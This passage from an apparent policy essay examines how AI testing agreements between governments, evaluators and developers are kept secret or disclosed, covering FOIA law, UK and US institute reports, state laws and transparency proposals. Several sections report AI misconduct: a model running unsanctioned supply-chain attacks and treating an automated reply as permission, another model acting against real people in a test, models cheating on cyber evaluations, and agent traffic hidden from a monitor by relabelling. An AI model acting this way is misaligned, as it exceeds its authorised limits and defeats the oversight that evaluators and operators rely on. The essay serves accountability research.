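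Privilege, which protects internal advice and the president's communications, is the weakest ground for withholding the framework. The part that covers officials' deliberations is discretionary, and the Freedom of the Press Foundation, which campaigns for access to records, calls it the "withhold it because you want to" exemption. It is meant for drafts and recommendations, so it should not cover a finished policy, and Axios reported that the companies saw a final copy in August. Showing a document to outside companies with their own interests also tends to defeat the claim that it is internal.

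Presidential privilege is broader and can cover final documents. But in 2013 a federal judge in Washington ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid, because the government had circulated it widely among agencies, beyond the president's close advisers. ONCD's case for withholding the framework is weaker in that respect, because its audience included competing private companies, but stronger if the framework is properly classified.

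The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado explained in an unrelated case that, even when an exemption is valid, an agency must release the parts of a document that are not exempt unless they are "inextricably intertwined" with the rest, and that a court can order it to do so. ONCD says no part of the 60 pages could reasonably be released. That is plausible for an email of customers' names, but hard to believe of a seven-page framework that, by all accounts, includes a statement that nothing in it restricts open models once developers have released them. A judge could test the claim by reading the seven pages in private. If that happens, the most likely outcome is a partial release, with the security arrangements and anything about thresholds blacked out, and most of the partners' names will probably stay secret.

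### How a request for a CAISI agreement might go

Protect Democracy's suit concerns the framework, not CAISI's agreements with individual developers. NIST holds those agreements, and a request for one would raise different questions.

If a journalist asked NIST for its agreement with Microsoft, NIST would have 20 working days to respond, although agencies often take far longer. If the agreement contained information that Microsoft considers confidential, NIST would normally tell the company and let it object. If NIST decided to release the information anyway, Microsoft could sue to prevent it.

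The exemption for business information would be the main obstacle to disclosure. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2019, information counts as confidential if its owner usually keeps it private, at least when the government has promised to do the same. Before then, many courts had also required proof that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. Under a 2016 amendment, an agency must also be able to foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects in order to withhold information.

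The result would probably vary from clause to clause. The name of an unreleased model or the details of a secure connection would stay private. NIST would find it harder to defend withholding the agreement's purpose, its length, how either side can end it or who may publish the results, because these reveal little about Microsoft's technology. NIST and Microsoft also negotiated those terms, so a court might not accept that NIST "obtained" them from the company. A clause making the whole agreement confidential would help Microsoft's case but could not exempt the document from FOIA, because an agency can't override the statute by contract.

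If the agreement is a CRADA, a stricter secrecy rule also applies. The CRADA law bans disclosure of a partner's trade secrets and of confidential commercial information that the government obtains from the partner during the work. The ordinary exemption lets an agency withhold such information, but the CRADA law would require NIST to do so.

The law also allows a laboratory to protect, for up to five years, information that the joint research produces if that information would have been a trade secret or confidential business data had it come from the company. Results from testing an unreleased model might well qualify, but NIST could not use this protection to hide everything its testers learned.

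Neither rule clearly covers the text of a CRADA, because both concern information that comes out of the work and the agreement exists before the work starts. An annex on the company's contribution might include confidential details, such as a description of its safeguards, but NIST could black those out. The legal form of the agreement therefore matters less for access to the terms than for access to the findings. Under an MoU, only FOIA's ordinary exemptions would protect the findings.

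### Agreements between governments

American law requires more disclosure of agreements with foreign governments than of agreements with companies. The Case-Zablocki Act has long required the State Department to report binding international agreements to Congress. In 2022 Congress extended the act to some non-binding documents because administrations were increasingly using them in place of treaties and binding agreements. The change took effect in September 2023. The department must send the text of a qualifying document to Congress and usually publish it within 120 days after it takes effect.

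A non-binding document qualifies for publication if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant effect on American foreign policy, or if the leader of either party on the House or Senate foreign affairs committee asks about it in writing. The US-UK memorandum on AI testing dates from April 2024, so the extended act applied to it. Whether it qualified is debatable, because officials in 2024 could have regarded an agreement between two small testing institutes as a technical matter. The case for publication is stronger now that access to American models has become a diplomatic issue between the two countries, and one of those committee leaders could settle the question by asking about the memorandum in writing.

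However, the act exempts non-binding documents made under the powers of the Defense Department or an intelligence agency. Executive Order 14409 gave the NSA, which is both part of the Defense Department and an intelligence agency, the central role in deciding which models to review. A non-binding agreement between the NSA and its British counterpart to share models or test results could therefore stay unpublished, even though a similar one between CAISI and AISI might have to be published. The act also does not apply to CAISI's agreements with American companies or to the memorandum between Britain and Australia.

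Britain has no equivalent duty. Under a 2010 act, the government must present most treaties to Parliament before ratifying them, but a memorandum of understanding is not a treaty. Ministers can publish a memorandum, as DSIT did with its company memoranda, or announce only its main points.

### Requests under British law

The Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers government departments, including the one AISI is part of. Anyone in any country can ask for AISI's testing terms with a developer, and the department should normally answer within 20 working days. Most of the exemptions are "qualified", so the department must weigh the public interest in disclosure against the harm. A few are "absolute" and don't require this comparison.

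The commercial exemption, section 43, is qualified. The department could use it if disclosure would be likely to harm a developer's commercial interests or the department's own. AISI could argue with some justification that companies would share less if their terms became public. This argument is strongest for details that would help a rival or an attacker, and weaker for a clause on who may publish the results.

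A company might prefer section 41, an absolute exemption that covers only information the department obtained from someone else in confidence. In 2006 a tribunal held that the terms of a concluded contract between Derry City Council, which owned the local airport, and the airline Ryanair were not information the council had obtained from Ryanair, because both sides had agreed them. The tribunal also rejected the council's commercial argument and ordered disclosure. On that reasoning, AISI could use section 41 for a document describing a company's classifiers but probably not for the agreement under which the company supplied it.

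If the department refused to release the whole memorandum with Australia, it would probably cite section 27, on international relations. This exemption is qualified, and the department would have to show that disclosure was likely to damage relations with Australia or would reveal something Australia had supplied in confidence. That would be hard to show for the memorandum's aims, which Australia has already published, but easier for any clause on sharing companies' models.

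Two further exemptions concern national security. Section 24 is qualified and applies when secrecy is needed to safeguard national security, and a minister can certify that the exemption is needed. Section 23 is absolute and covers any information that came from, or relates to, the security and intelligence bodies listed in the act. The list does not include AISI, but it does include GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, which the National Cyber Security Centre is part of. If the centre helped AISI write the security terms of a testing agreement, the department could withhold those terms without considering the public interest.

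## Who may publish the test results

Test findings usually become public because the evaluator or the developer chooses to publish them, and rarely through a freedom-of-information request. Neither NIST's statutes nor any British act requires a government tester to report what it learned about a company's model.

Suppose a tester at AISI discovers, a week before launch, that a model attacks computers it was instructed to leave alone. AISI tells the developer, which can try to fix the fault. The developer may have a contractual right to comment on AISI's report, delay it or veto it, but AISI's testing terms are secret. AISI's staff are civil servants, so ministers can tell them not to publish. If the finding drew on intelligence or would help an attacker, security officials can press AISI to cut parts of the report, or they can classify the finding. Meanwhile, the developer can publish its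 own account in its launch documents, so it often describes the finding first.

### Joint reports by two governments

In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly published two reports on models they had tested before release. The first, on 19 November, covered Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the second, on 18 December, covered OpenAI's o1. Government scientists wrote both reports, which named the models and compared them with earlier ones. The first included a finding unfavorable to Anthropic, that publicly known attacks got past Claude's built-in safeguards in most of the American institute's tests.

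AISI's blog lists no later joint report on an American model. The next joint assessment of a single model, published in July 2026, covered Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The main exercise in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models, tested with their safeguards switched off, averaged 28.5 steps.

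The written findings do not name those American models. They give one average for the group and the results of the two best, which finished the attack in six and seven of their ten attempts. Readers can tell that some American products can break into a weakly defended network on their own, but not which companies make them.

### System cards

A developer publishes a system card with a new model to describe its abilities, its risks and the results of testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, devotes about two pages to AISI's tests of the model's alignment and less than a page to Apollo Research's. Another page covers AISI's work on monitorability, or how well people can tell what the model is doing by watching its reasoning and actions. The card is more than 70 pages long and also reports OpenAI's own tests, on subjects from jailbreaks to health advice.

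On 28 September AISI published a fuller account. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that before the launch AISI tested whether the model would attack targets outside the limits of a security exercise. Other language models simulated the whole scenario, so nothing GPT-6 Astra did could reach a real computer. AISI looked in particular for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people install.

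GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-6 Astra still did so occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the exercise to listed local targets. The model often asked permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

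Each document leaves out something a careful reader would want. AISI had turned off the classifiers that normally block hacking, so its figures show what the model attempts, not what a customer could make it do. AISI also warned that the model might have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. By late October AISI had not posted about its monitorability work on its blog, so OpenAI's page was the main public account of it. In two pages, the system card can include little about how the testers worked, and for 25 days customers had no text by AISI to check it against.

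The Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 launches left the public even more dependent on the developers for test results. Transformer reported in July that the companies' system cards for these models list several vulnerabilities AISI found, but AISI's blog has no report on the tests before launch. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore decided which of those vulnerabilities to mention and how serious to make them sound. The cards list no vulnerabilities found by CAISI. CAISI may have found none, the companies may have left its findings out, or the government may not have wanted them published.

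AISI did write about Mythos 5 later, after the model had acted against real people during one of AISI's own tests. In October it reported that it had replayed the scenario and found that telling the model its target was real did not lower the rate of attack. Anthropic published its own assessment the same month and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Readers could compare the two accounts because the incident was already public and both organisations had to explain it. Neither has the same reason to write at length about a safeguard that failed in testing without the public knowing.

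### AISI's reports on named models

AISI has the most control over wording in its own reports, but it still depends on the developer for access to the next model, which might lead it to soften its conclusions. It seems able to publish an unflattering comparison, as it did in the GPT-6 Astra report, without losing access. On 1 December it published results for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which it had also tested without cyber safeguards.

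AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI spent five months building the network and expected no model released in 2026 to break in. Security designers reviewed it, and nobody deliberately left a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, and a typical run took about 15 hours and cost $168. AISI added that the results are only a lower bound on what these models can do.

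The National Cyber Security Centre called the same results "a significant step up in cyber-capability" and advised organisations to take old systems offline and treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date. This advice is a good argument for publishing such results even when a developer's safeguards are working, since companies need time to strengthen their networks before someone obtains a similar model without safeguards.

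### Pooled results

An evaluator can also publish combined results from many models. AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of evaluations. It reported that AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, although finding one was taking much longer as safeguards improved. AISI used a similar approach in July 2026, when it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

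Pooling results across companies lets an evaluator use confidential tests to inform the public without revealing any one company's results, which gives developers less reason to object. But it also means no company has to answer for its own results. A hospital choosing between two chatbots can't use an average, and trends are published too late to affect the launch of the models they cover.

| Publication | Who wrote it | When it appeared |
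|---|---|---|
| Report on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | American and British institutes | 28 days after the model's release |
| Report on o1 (2024) | American and British institutes | 13 days after release |
| Report on Kimi K3 (2026) | American and British institutes | 7 days after release |
| GPT-6 Astra system card (2026) | OpenAI | With the model |
| Report on GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks (2026) | AISI | 25 days after the system card |
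| Report on Zero Energy (2026) | AISI | 89 days after GPT-6 Astra's system card |
| Frontier AI Trends Report (2025) | AISI | Up to two years after the tests |

AISI may not have finished building the network when GPT-6 Astra came out, so the long wait for the Zero Energy results doesn't show that OpenAI delayed them.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

In June 2026 the White House reportedly stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, though CAISI carried on testing. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal story, attributes the instruction to officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that the halt would last while the administration implemented Executive Order 14409. They also said that in May, while the order was still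 being completed, White House officials had told CAISI to take down its announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

The administration gave no official reason. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. The Journal's sources said some officials saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more say over testing.

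Security is the most plausible justification for withholding test results, because a detailed report on what a new model can attack could help criminals. The executive order also let the NSA's director decide when to share the government's classified assessments with developers and researchers. But security concerns do not justify stopping every report on an American model. Britain's AISI has since published the results of hacking tests on OpenAI's latest models, so attackers can already read much of what the US government might want to withhold.

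The explanation that the halt was temporary also became less convincing. The White House finalised its voluntary framework in August, yet the Associated Press reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research. Implementing an order can take longer than writing a framework, but nobody in the government has named a date or a condition for ending the halt.

The halt was never complete. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on another Chinese model, is dated 8 July, and NIST (2026) released it on 17 July. The joint report on Kimi K3 followed six days later. Americans can therefore learn from the government how easily a Chinese model's safeguards fail, but can find nothing equally detailed on the American products that most of them use.

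A ministry can also influence how readers understand a finding without suppressing it. When CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025, the Commerce Department's announcement, published by NIST, opened with Secretary Howard Lutnick's statement that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Test scores can show that one model trails another, but whether a country should avoid foreign products is a political judgement, which readers who stopped at the announcement could have mistaken for a result. The GLM-5.2 assessment is more measured, and rates that model's overall ability as equal to that of an American model released about six months earlier.

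### What Congress asked

The first known objection from Congress came from Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina who supported a larger role for the NSA. In a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, he asked the administration to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's public reports had warned American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models.

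Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August to ask for the "specific justifications" for blocking CAISI's reports and removing the documents about its agreements. He wanted a reply by 1 September. The reports that did come out had reportedly stopped covering whether Chinese models repeat party propaganda, although the administration's own AI Action Plan had told CAISI to study this and publish the results as appropriate. Khanna asked whether CAISI would test for propaganda in future, because outsiders could not tell whether it had stopped testing or only stopped publishing the results.

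Ten days earlier, the five Democratic senators who called the administration's standards opaque had asked how it decides to restrict access to models. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that they wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. That format would also suit test results, because officials could publish the main finding and keep the attack method secret.

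Khanna appears to have received no public reply. In October, Democrats were still pressing the White House over the unpublished framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). Their requests will carry more weight in January, when they take control of both houses and their committee chairs gain the power to subpoena documents. Incoming chairs have already promised to investigate AI companies and the White House's ties to industry (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

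### What the American center publishes now

The center, now called CAISSI, has not gone silent. In October it issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents slip their controls during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. It wrote them with the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. On 24 November it asked for public comment on a draft about measuring how far AI increases what people can do, as NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the administration's official term for AI.)

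These publications are about methods. In late November, the latest assessment of a named model on the center's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, was still that of GLM-5.2, although the page also lists evaluating American systems as part of the center's work. The Associated Press's statement that the center has stopped publishing its research is therefore a little too broad, but it is right about the reports that matter most to users of American models.

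Some results have come out through a private partner. Scale AI tested roughly 30 advanced models on a new chemistry benchmark it developed with the center. FedScoop reports that the models answered about half the questions correctly and the best about two-thirds. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose. A company can publish such figures without waiting for the White House, but it may have commercial relationships with the developers it tests.

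The voluntary framework does not require the government or companies to release results, or even to disclose that a company took part, CBS News reported in September. A developer could therefore advertise that the government had reviewed its model, and the public would have no official text to check the claim against.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required AI developers to make some disclosures since 1 January 2026. Its strictest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The largest recent models exceed that computing threshold.

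Such a developer must publish a safety framework that includes how it uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. Whenever it releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a summary of its own assessments of those risks, the results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". It may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

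The law doesn't require a developer to hire an outside evaluator. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but the legislature dropped that requirement. A developer that uses an outside evaluator doesn't have to publish the evaluator's report or give the evaluator final approval of a summary. It could comply by stating that an institute had tested the model for two weeks and then describing the results itself.

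SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If AISI found that a model often attacked forbidden targets, and the developer wrote that outside testing had raised no concerns, the attorney general would have a case. A developer that mentioned the tests but left out the attack rate would be much harder to pursue. The attorney general would also need to know what AISI had found, which is difficult if the contract keeps it secret.

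The law requires a new report only when the developer releases a new or substantially modified model, so a finding published 25 days after launch would not require one. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape control, but not when it does so in an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour. That exclusion would cover most of what an outside tester finds about deception.

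The act also bars developers from using contracts to stop employees who work on critical safety risks from reporting a serious danger to the authorities. This protection covers only a developer's own employees, so an outside evaluator who signed a nondisclosure agreement can't rely on it. An OpenAI engineer may therefore have more legal freedom to warn California authorities about a dangerous model than a contractor OpenAI brought in to test it.

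New York's RAISE Act gives evaluators no right to publish over a developer's objection. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments agreed with the legislature brought it close to the Californian law, including on how developers describe the role of outside evaluators. The main differences are a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a new office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. That office could ask developers for more detail about their outside tests than a published summary gives.

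## What the terms should require to be made public

Neither California's nor New York's law on AI developers requires anyone to publish an agreement for outside testing. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that Illinois's SB 315 makes large developers hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with it.

Researchers and campaigners proposed much fuller disclosure in the autumn of 2026. Some want to publish an agreement's terms, others the testing methods or the results. These proposals need to be considered separately, because a good reason for keeping a jailbreak secret is seldom a good reason for keeping secret the clause on who may write about it.

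### What the proposals would disclose

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, wrote about embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer's offices with access like a senior employee's. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host such evaluators. The paper would have the two sides agree in advance on access, the handling of secrets, the evaluator's independence and its legal protection. It then compares four levels of public disclosure:

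- Nothing at all. Developers would find this easiest to accept, but they would face no public pressure to fix what the evaluator found.
- A statement naming the developer, the purpose and the dates. Readers might take the fact of a review as proof that the developer's practices were sound.
- A summary of the scope, the access, the main findings and the recommendations. Readers could not check the evidence, and the two sides might argue over whether to include, for example, a near miss that harmed nobody.
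- A detailed report with methods and evidence, which could also summarise the terms of the engagement. It would take more work and expose more secrets.

Charnock and colleagues recommend a detailed public report at least every three months. Before publication, the developer would have a limited time to correct errors and redact sensitive facts, but could not redact findings just because they were unfavourable. The evaluator would tell readers whether any redaction affected its conclusions, and the developer would publish its response.

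The paper also discusses an exit clause, which would let the developer block the findings as long as the public still learned the engagement's purpose and dates. Such a clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but developers would probably use it on the reports that the public most needs. The paper concludes that developers should not be able to block publication.

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group for testing organisations, wants similar openness. Its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), dated 18 September, has more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The signatories want embedded evaluators to be open about their methods, findings and access, and about "the broader terms of the evaluation". Companies would limit their non-disclosure agreements and could redact only to protect intellectual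 property, customers, privacy, security or public safety. The letter calls for a time limit on redaction but does not say how long it should be.

The forum's longer standard, AEF-1, covers independence in more detail. An evaluator fills in a checklist on matters such as whether the developer controlled the evaluator and whether anyone on the project also worked for the developer or a direct competitor. The evaluator publishes the checklist with its results, as METR did in its *Frontier Risk Report*, so readers learn about the relationship only after the work is over.

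Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the questions are too narrow. One covers only simultaneous employment, whereas the journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months. METR answered "No" to the employment question in its November assessment of Anthropic, although one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for this, which suggests that the problem was the question rather than METR's honesty.

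AEF-1 is also less strict about evaluators taking money from a developer's competitor than from the developer itself. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, an AI research company, in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds its stake, the standard would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from the role on that ground alone.

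In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 9 October 2026), Mingyan Liu objects that under Executive Order 14409 the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch a mistake. Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres take no money from developers because their sponsors restrict outside work. Cleared officials would still make the final decision.

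Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" who get models early. The public would then know how a company qualifies, while the benchmark stayed classified. This would help companies that want to become partners more than people who want to know what developers and the government have promised each other. The research centres are also only partly independent, because their sponsors include the department that the NSA belongs to.

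Other proposals concern what evaluators and developers write about their tests. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) offers a reporting template that covers limits on access, which audiences received the results at each stage, and any legal or strategic constraint on publication. Such a card could show that a developer had known of a finding for weeks before its customers did. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for developers' reports on chemical and biological tests, which would explain what the developers tested, how they tested it and how the results affected their decisions.

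Government institutes have begun to discuss the same question but have not settled how much to share about their methods. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes maximum transparency as the default, with enough detail for others to judge an evaluation and, where feasible, repeat it. AISI's summary of the proposal adds that evaluators would hold back sensitive material, such as test questions about weapons and insights into jailbreaks.

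Under some proposals, only the participants would learn the terms. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) recommends that the organisers of joint testing write down the terms, duration and renewal of access, share them with all participants and make them last several years. Kenya's access in a joint exercise on AI agents did poorly against this recommendation, because the public record does not show how long it lasted or whether Kenya could renew it.

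### Why publish the terms

Published terms help readers judge an evaluator's independence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the safety policies of 12 developers. For commitments to share evaluation results, Anthropic scored 77% and Google DeepMind 43%. All 12 scored zero on the narrower question of whether they promised to let outside evaluators report without suppression. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since proposed that developers should not be able to redact findings merely because they are unfavourable. Readers would need to see Anthropic's contract with an evaluator to know whether the company had bound itself to that rule.

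The inquiry into OpenAI's Hugging Face incident shows why redaction rights should be made public. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the inquiry's scope and terms. METR and Redwood Research explained how much the redactions mattered. A reader who knows that OpenAI could make redactions will not treat a gap in their report as a sign that nothing happened.

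Companies that were not included in the discussions also need to know the rules. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers worry that a framework written with the largest companies will steer customers towards "government-approved" closed models. Companies that publish their models' weights could not tell whether they were allowed to submit a model for review, or what submitting one would mean. The secrecy may also discourage some companies from volunteering. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported industry fears that companies without a briefing would stay out because they knew too little about the scheme.

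Legislators need the terms to check whether officials are acting within the law. A lawmaker who can see that an agreement rests on NIST's power to study AI systems can ask whether that power covers routine checks before every launch. In their letter to President Trump, ARI and others also argued that Congress needs the whole framework while it writes its own rules. They accepted that the government might withhold some portions, but not the framework's standards, requirements, structure or operational details.

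Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* compares the order with drug approval, vehicle safety and environmental permits. Agencies in those fields use some mix of published criteria, public comment and records that a court can review. The comparison is limited because those agencies can refuse permission or require a recall, while the order creates only a voluntary review. But a voluntary scheme can affect who gets a powerful model first, and companies that lose out have little to challenge if they cannot see the rules.

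### The reasons given for secrecy

The White House gave no public reason in August for keeping the framework private. It declined to comment to Axios and did not respond when Semafor asked why. Semafor's sources said officials told the companies at the briefing that they planned a public event later that month to promote the framework.

In October, the government refused Protect Democracy's request and gave its first formal reasons, including that the framework was classified. These grounds for refusal do not explain which parts of the framework would do damage if released. Publishing a threshold that triggers review might help a developer stay just below it, but it is much harder to see how publishing a clause on notice periods could harm national security.

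### Which objections apply to what

The fear of helping attackers is most justified for test methods, because a working jailbreak or a set of questions that probes for weapons knowledge would help someone who wants to misuse a model. Evaluators also have reason to keep their questions private because a model trained on them may answer from memory, and the test would then no longer measure ability.

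Evaluators can still show that they did not change a test plan after seeing the results, even if they keep the plan private at first. One tool that *Evaluation Cards* suggests is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a document. The evaluator writes its plan and publishes only the fingerprint before testing starts. When it later releases the plan, anyone can recalculate the fingerprint and check that it matches, although a match doesn't show that the plan was good.

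The danger of publishing results depends on timing. In its March test at Anthropic, METR found that one monitor covered only traffic that Anthropic's software labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic and hid it from the monitor. Publishing this before the flaw was fixed would have shown a malicious insider how to evade the monitor, but publishing it afterwards helps other developers look for the same mistake. A fixed delay therefore makes more sense than a permanent ban, though some findings, such as a new way to make a pathogen, should stay secret.

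Publishing most terms of an agreement, like its length and the deadline for reporting security breaches, would help an attacker very little. A few details should stay confidential, such as where a tester stores a model and which staff can access it. The parties can put these in a private annex.

Only some disclosures put trade secrets at risk. An evaluator's report on a classifier may reveal how the classifier works, and a record of training methods could be very valuable to a rival. However, a company reveals no technology by disclosing that its agreement covers all models above a certain computing threshold. The price of an evaluation is commercially sensitive, but readers mainly need to know who paid and whether payment depended on the findings.

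Announcing a contract to test one unreleased model reveals that the model exists. For this reason, METR's staff avoid even denying that they have access to a model. The parties to such a contract should wait to announce it until the model launches, or until a date fixed in advance if it never does. Standing agreements like CAISI's don't have this problem because they cover whatever a company develops.

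The objection about candour is a serious one against publishing results, because engineers may say less to a tester if they expect their words to appear in a public report. Charnock and colleagues also worry that courts may be able to compel disclosure of incident reports and board minutes once a company has shared them. Evaluators can reduce the first problem by writing a full private report and a shorter public one, as METR did. Publishing the terms would not make either problem worse, and could make engineers more candid, since they would know in advance which of their words might become public.

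Officials can make the same objection about their internal advice, but it covers only drafts, not the agreement they finally sign.

Companies might also refuse to sign. This objection matters in a voluntary system, and developers do want to keep their discretion. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, repeatedly limits outside assessments to "appropriate" contexts in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025). A developer that insisted on a right to veto reports would probably prefer not to disclose it.

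The evidence so far suggests that publishing the terms would deter few companies. Three developers signed British memoranda that the government then published, though those texts contain little that a company would want to keep private. METR's work is better evidence, because four companies accepted a report they could not veto, on terms METR has since described. Anthropic later promised evaluators continuing access to its offices and systems. A rule that applied to every developer would reduce the risk of deterring companies further, because none could then gain by choosing the evaluator that agreed to the most secrecy.

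### Ten things to disclose

The proposals and objections together support a short list of facts that the parties should agree to publish when they sign. A page or two would be enough for most agreements.

- Parties: everyone who signs, and any other agency or contractor that may handle the model.
- Legal basis: the law under which a public body acts, and whether the document is binding. A private evaluator needs no special legal power.
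- Models covered: a definition that an outsider could apply, including whether it reaches models used only inside the company and changes to safeguards.
- Depth of access: the kinds of access, in broad categories like those of the RUSI study, without technical details.
- Payment: who pays whom, any investments or free use of models, and whether any reward depends on the findings.
- Confidentiality: what kinds of information the evaluator must protect, for how long, and with what exceptions for regulators and whistleblowers.
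- Publication rights: who may publish, how long the developer has to comment, what it may redact and whether it has a veto.
- Incident handling: whom the parties must tell, and how soon, if a test harms someone or a model leaks, who pays, and where the evaluator can turn if the developer ignores a serious finding.
- Duration: when access starts and ends, and how the parties renew it.
- Exit: how much notice each side gives, and what happens to models and unpublished findings.

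If officials have classified one of these items, they should say which. The parties should also publish any change to the terms, since the government renegotiated the 2024 American agreements without releasing the new versions.

The terms should require payment to be disclosed even when the evaluator is honest, because the money usually comes from the company being tested. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund. Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a clearinghouse that would both accredit and fund evaluators. Either could end the direct financial link between a developer and its evaluator. Until a system like that exists, disclosure at least lets readers know about the link.

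The agreement should also give the evaluator the right to publish a summary after a fixed period, perhaps 30 days for a fault the developer can repair, because disclosing publication rights would not by itself get results published. The summary should have redactions only on the narrow grounds the AI Evaluator Forum lists. A developer could ask for a longer delay if the fault remained dangerous, but the evaluator would say publicly that it was withholding something.

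### Four arrangements compared with the list

No published proposal contains this exact list, and the comparison below is an original test. The ratings are judgements based on the public record in early December 2026. "Yes" means that the parties themselves have disclosed the substance of the term, "partly" that their disclosure is incomplete or vague, and "no" that they have disclosed nothing useful. Leaks and anonymous briefings do not count. The British example is the memorandum with Google DeepMind, which has the most detail on access, and the private one is METR's arrangement with four companies for its *Frontier Risk Report*.

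| Disclosure | UK memorandum with Google DeepMind | CAISI's agreements | Framework under Executive Order 14409 | METR and four developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | Yes | Yes | Partly: agencies, not companies | Yes |
| Legal basis | Partly: says it is not binding | No | Partly: the order cites general powers | Not needed |
| Models covered | Partly: "frontier models" | Partly: "major new models" | Partly: the threshold is classified | Yes: each company's most capable internal model |
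| Depth of access | Partly: "priority technical access" | Partly: often reduced safeguards | No | Yes |
| Payment | Partly: no advantage in public contracts | No | No | Yes: no money, but free use of models |
| Confidentiality | No | No | Partly: topics, not rules | Partly: general rules |
| Publication rights | No | No | Partly: the NSA's director decides on sharing assessments | Yes |
| Incident handling | No | No | No | No |
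| Duration | Yes: 36 months | No | Partly: up to 30 days for each model | Yes: a single pilot |
| Exit | No | No | No | Yes |

The British memorandum gets only two full marks, although its full text is public, because it leaves out the working terms of testing. AISI could fill this gap by publishing a summary of its standard testing terms, without releasing its contracts.

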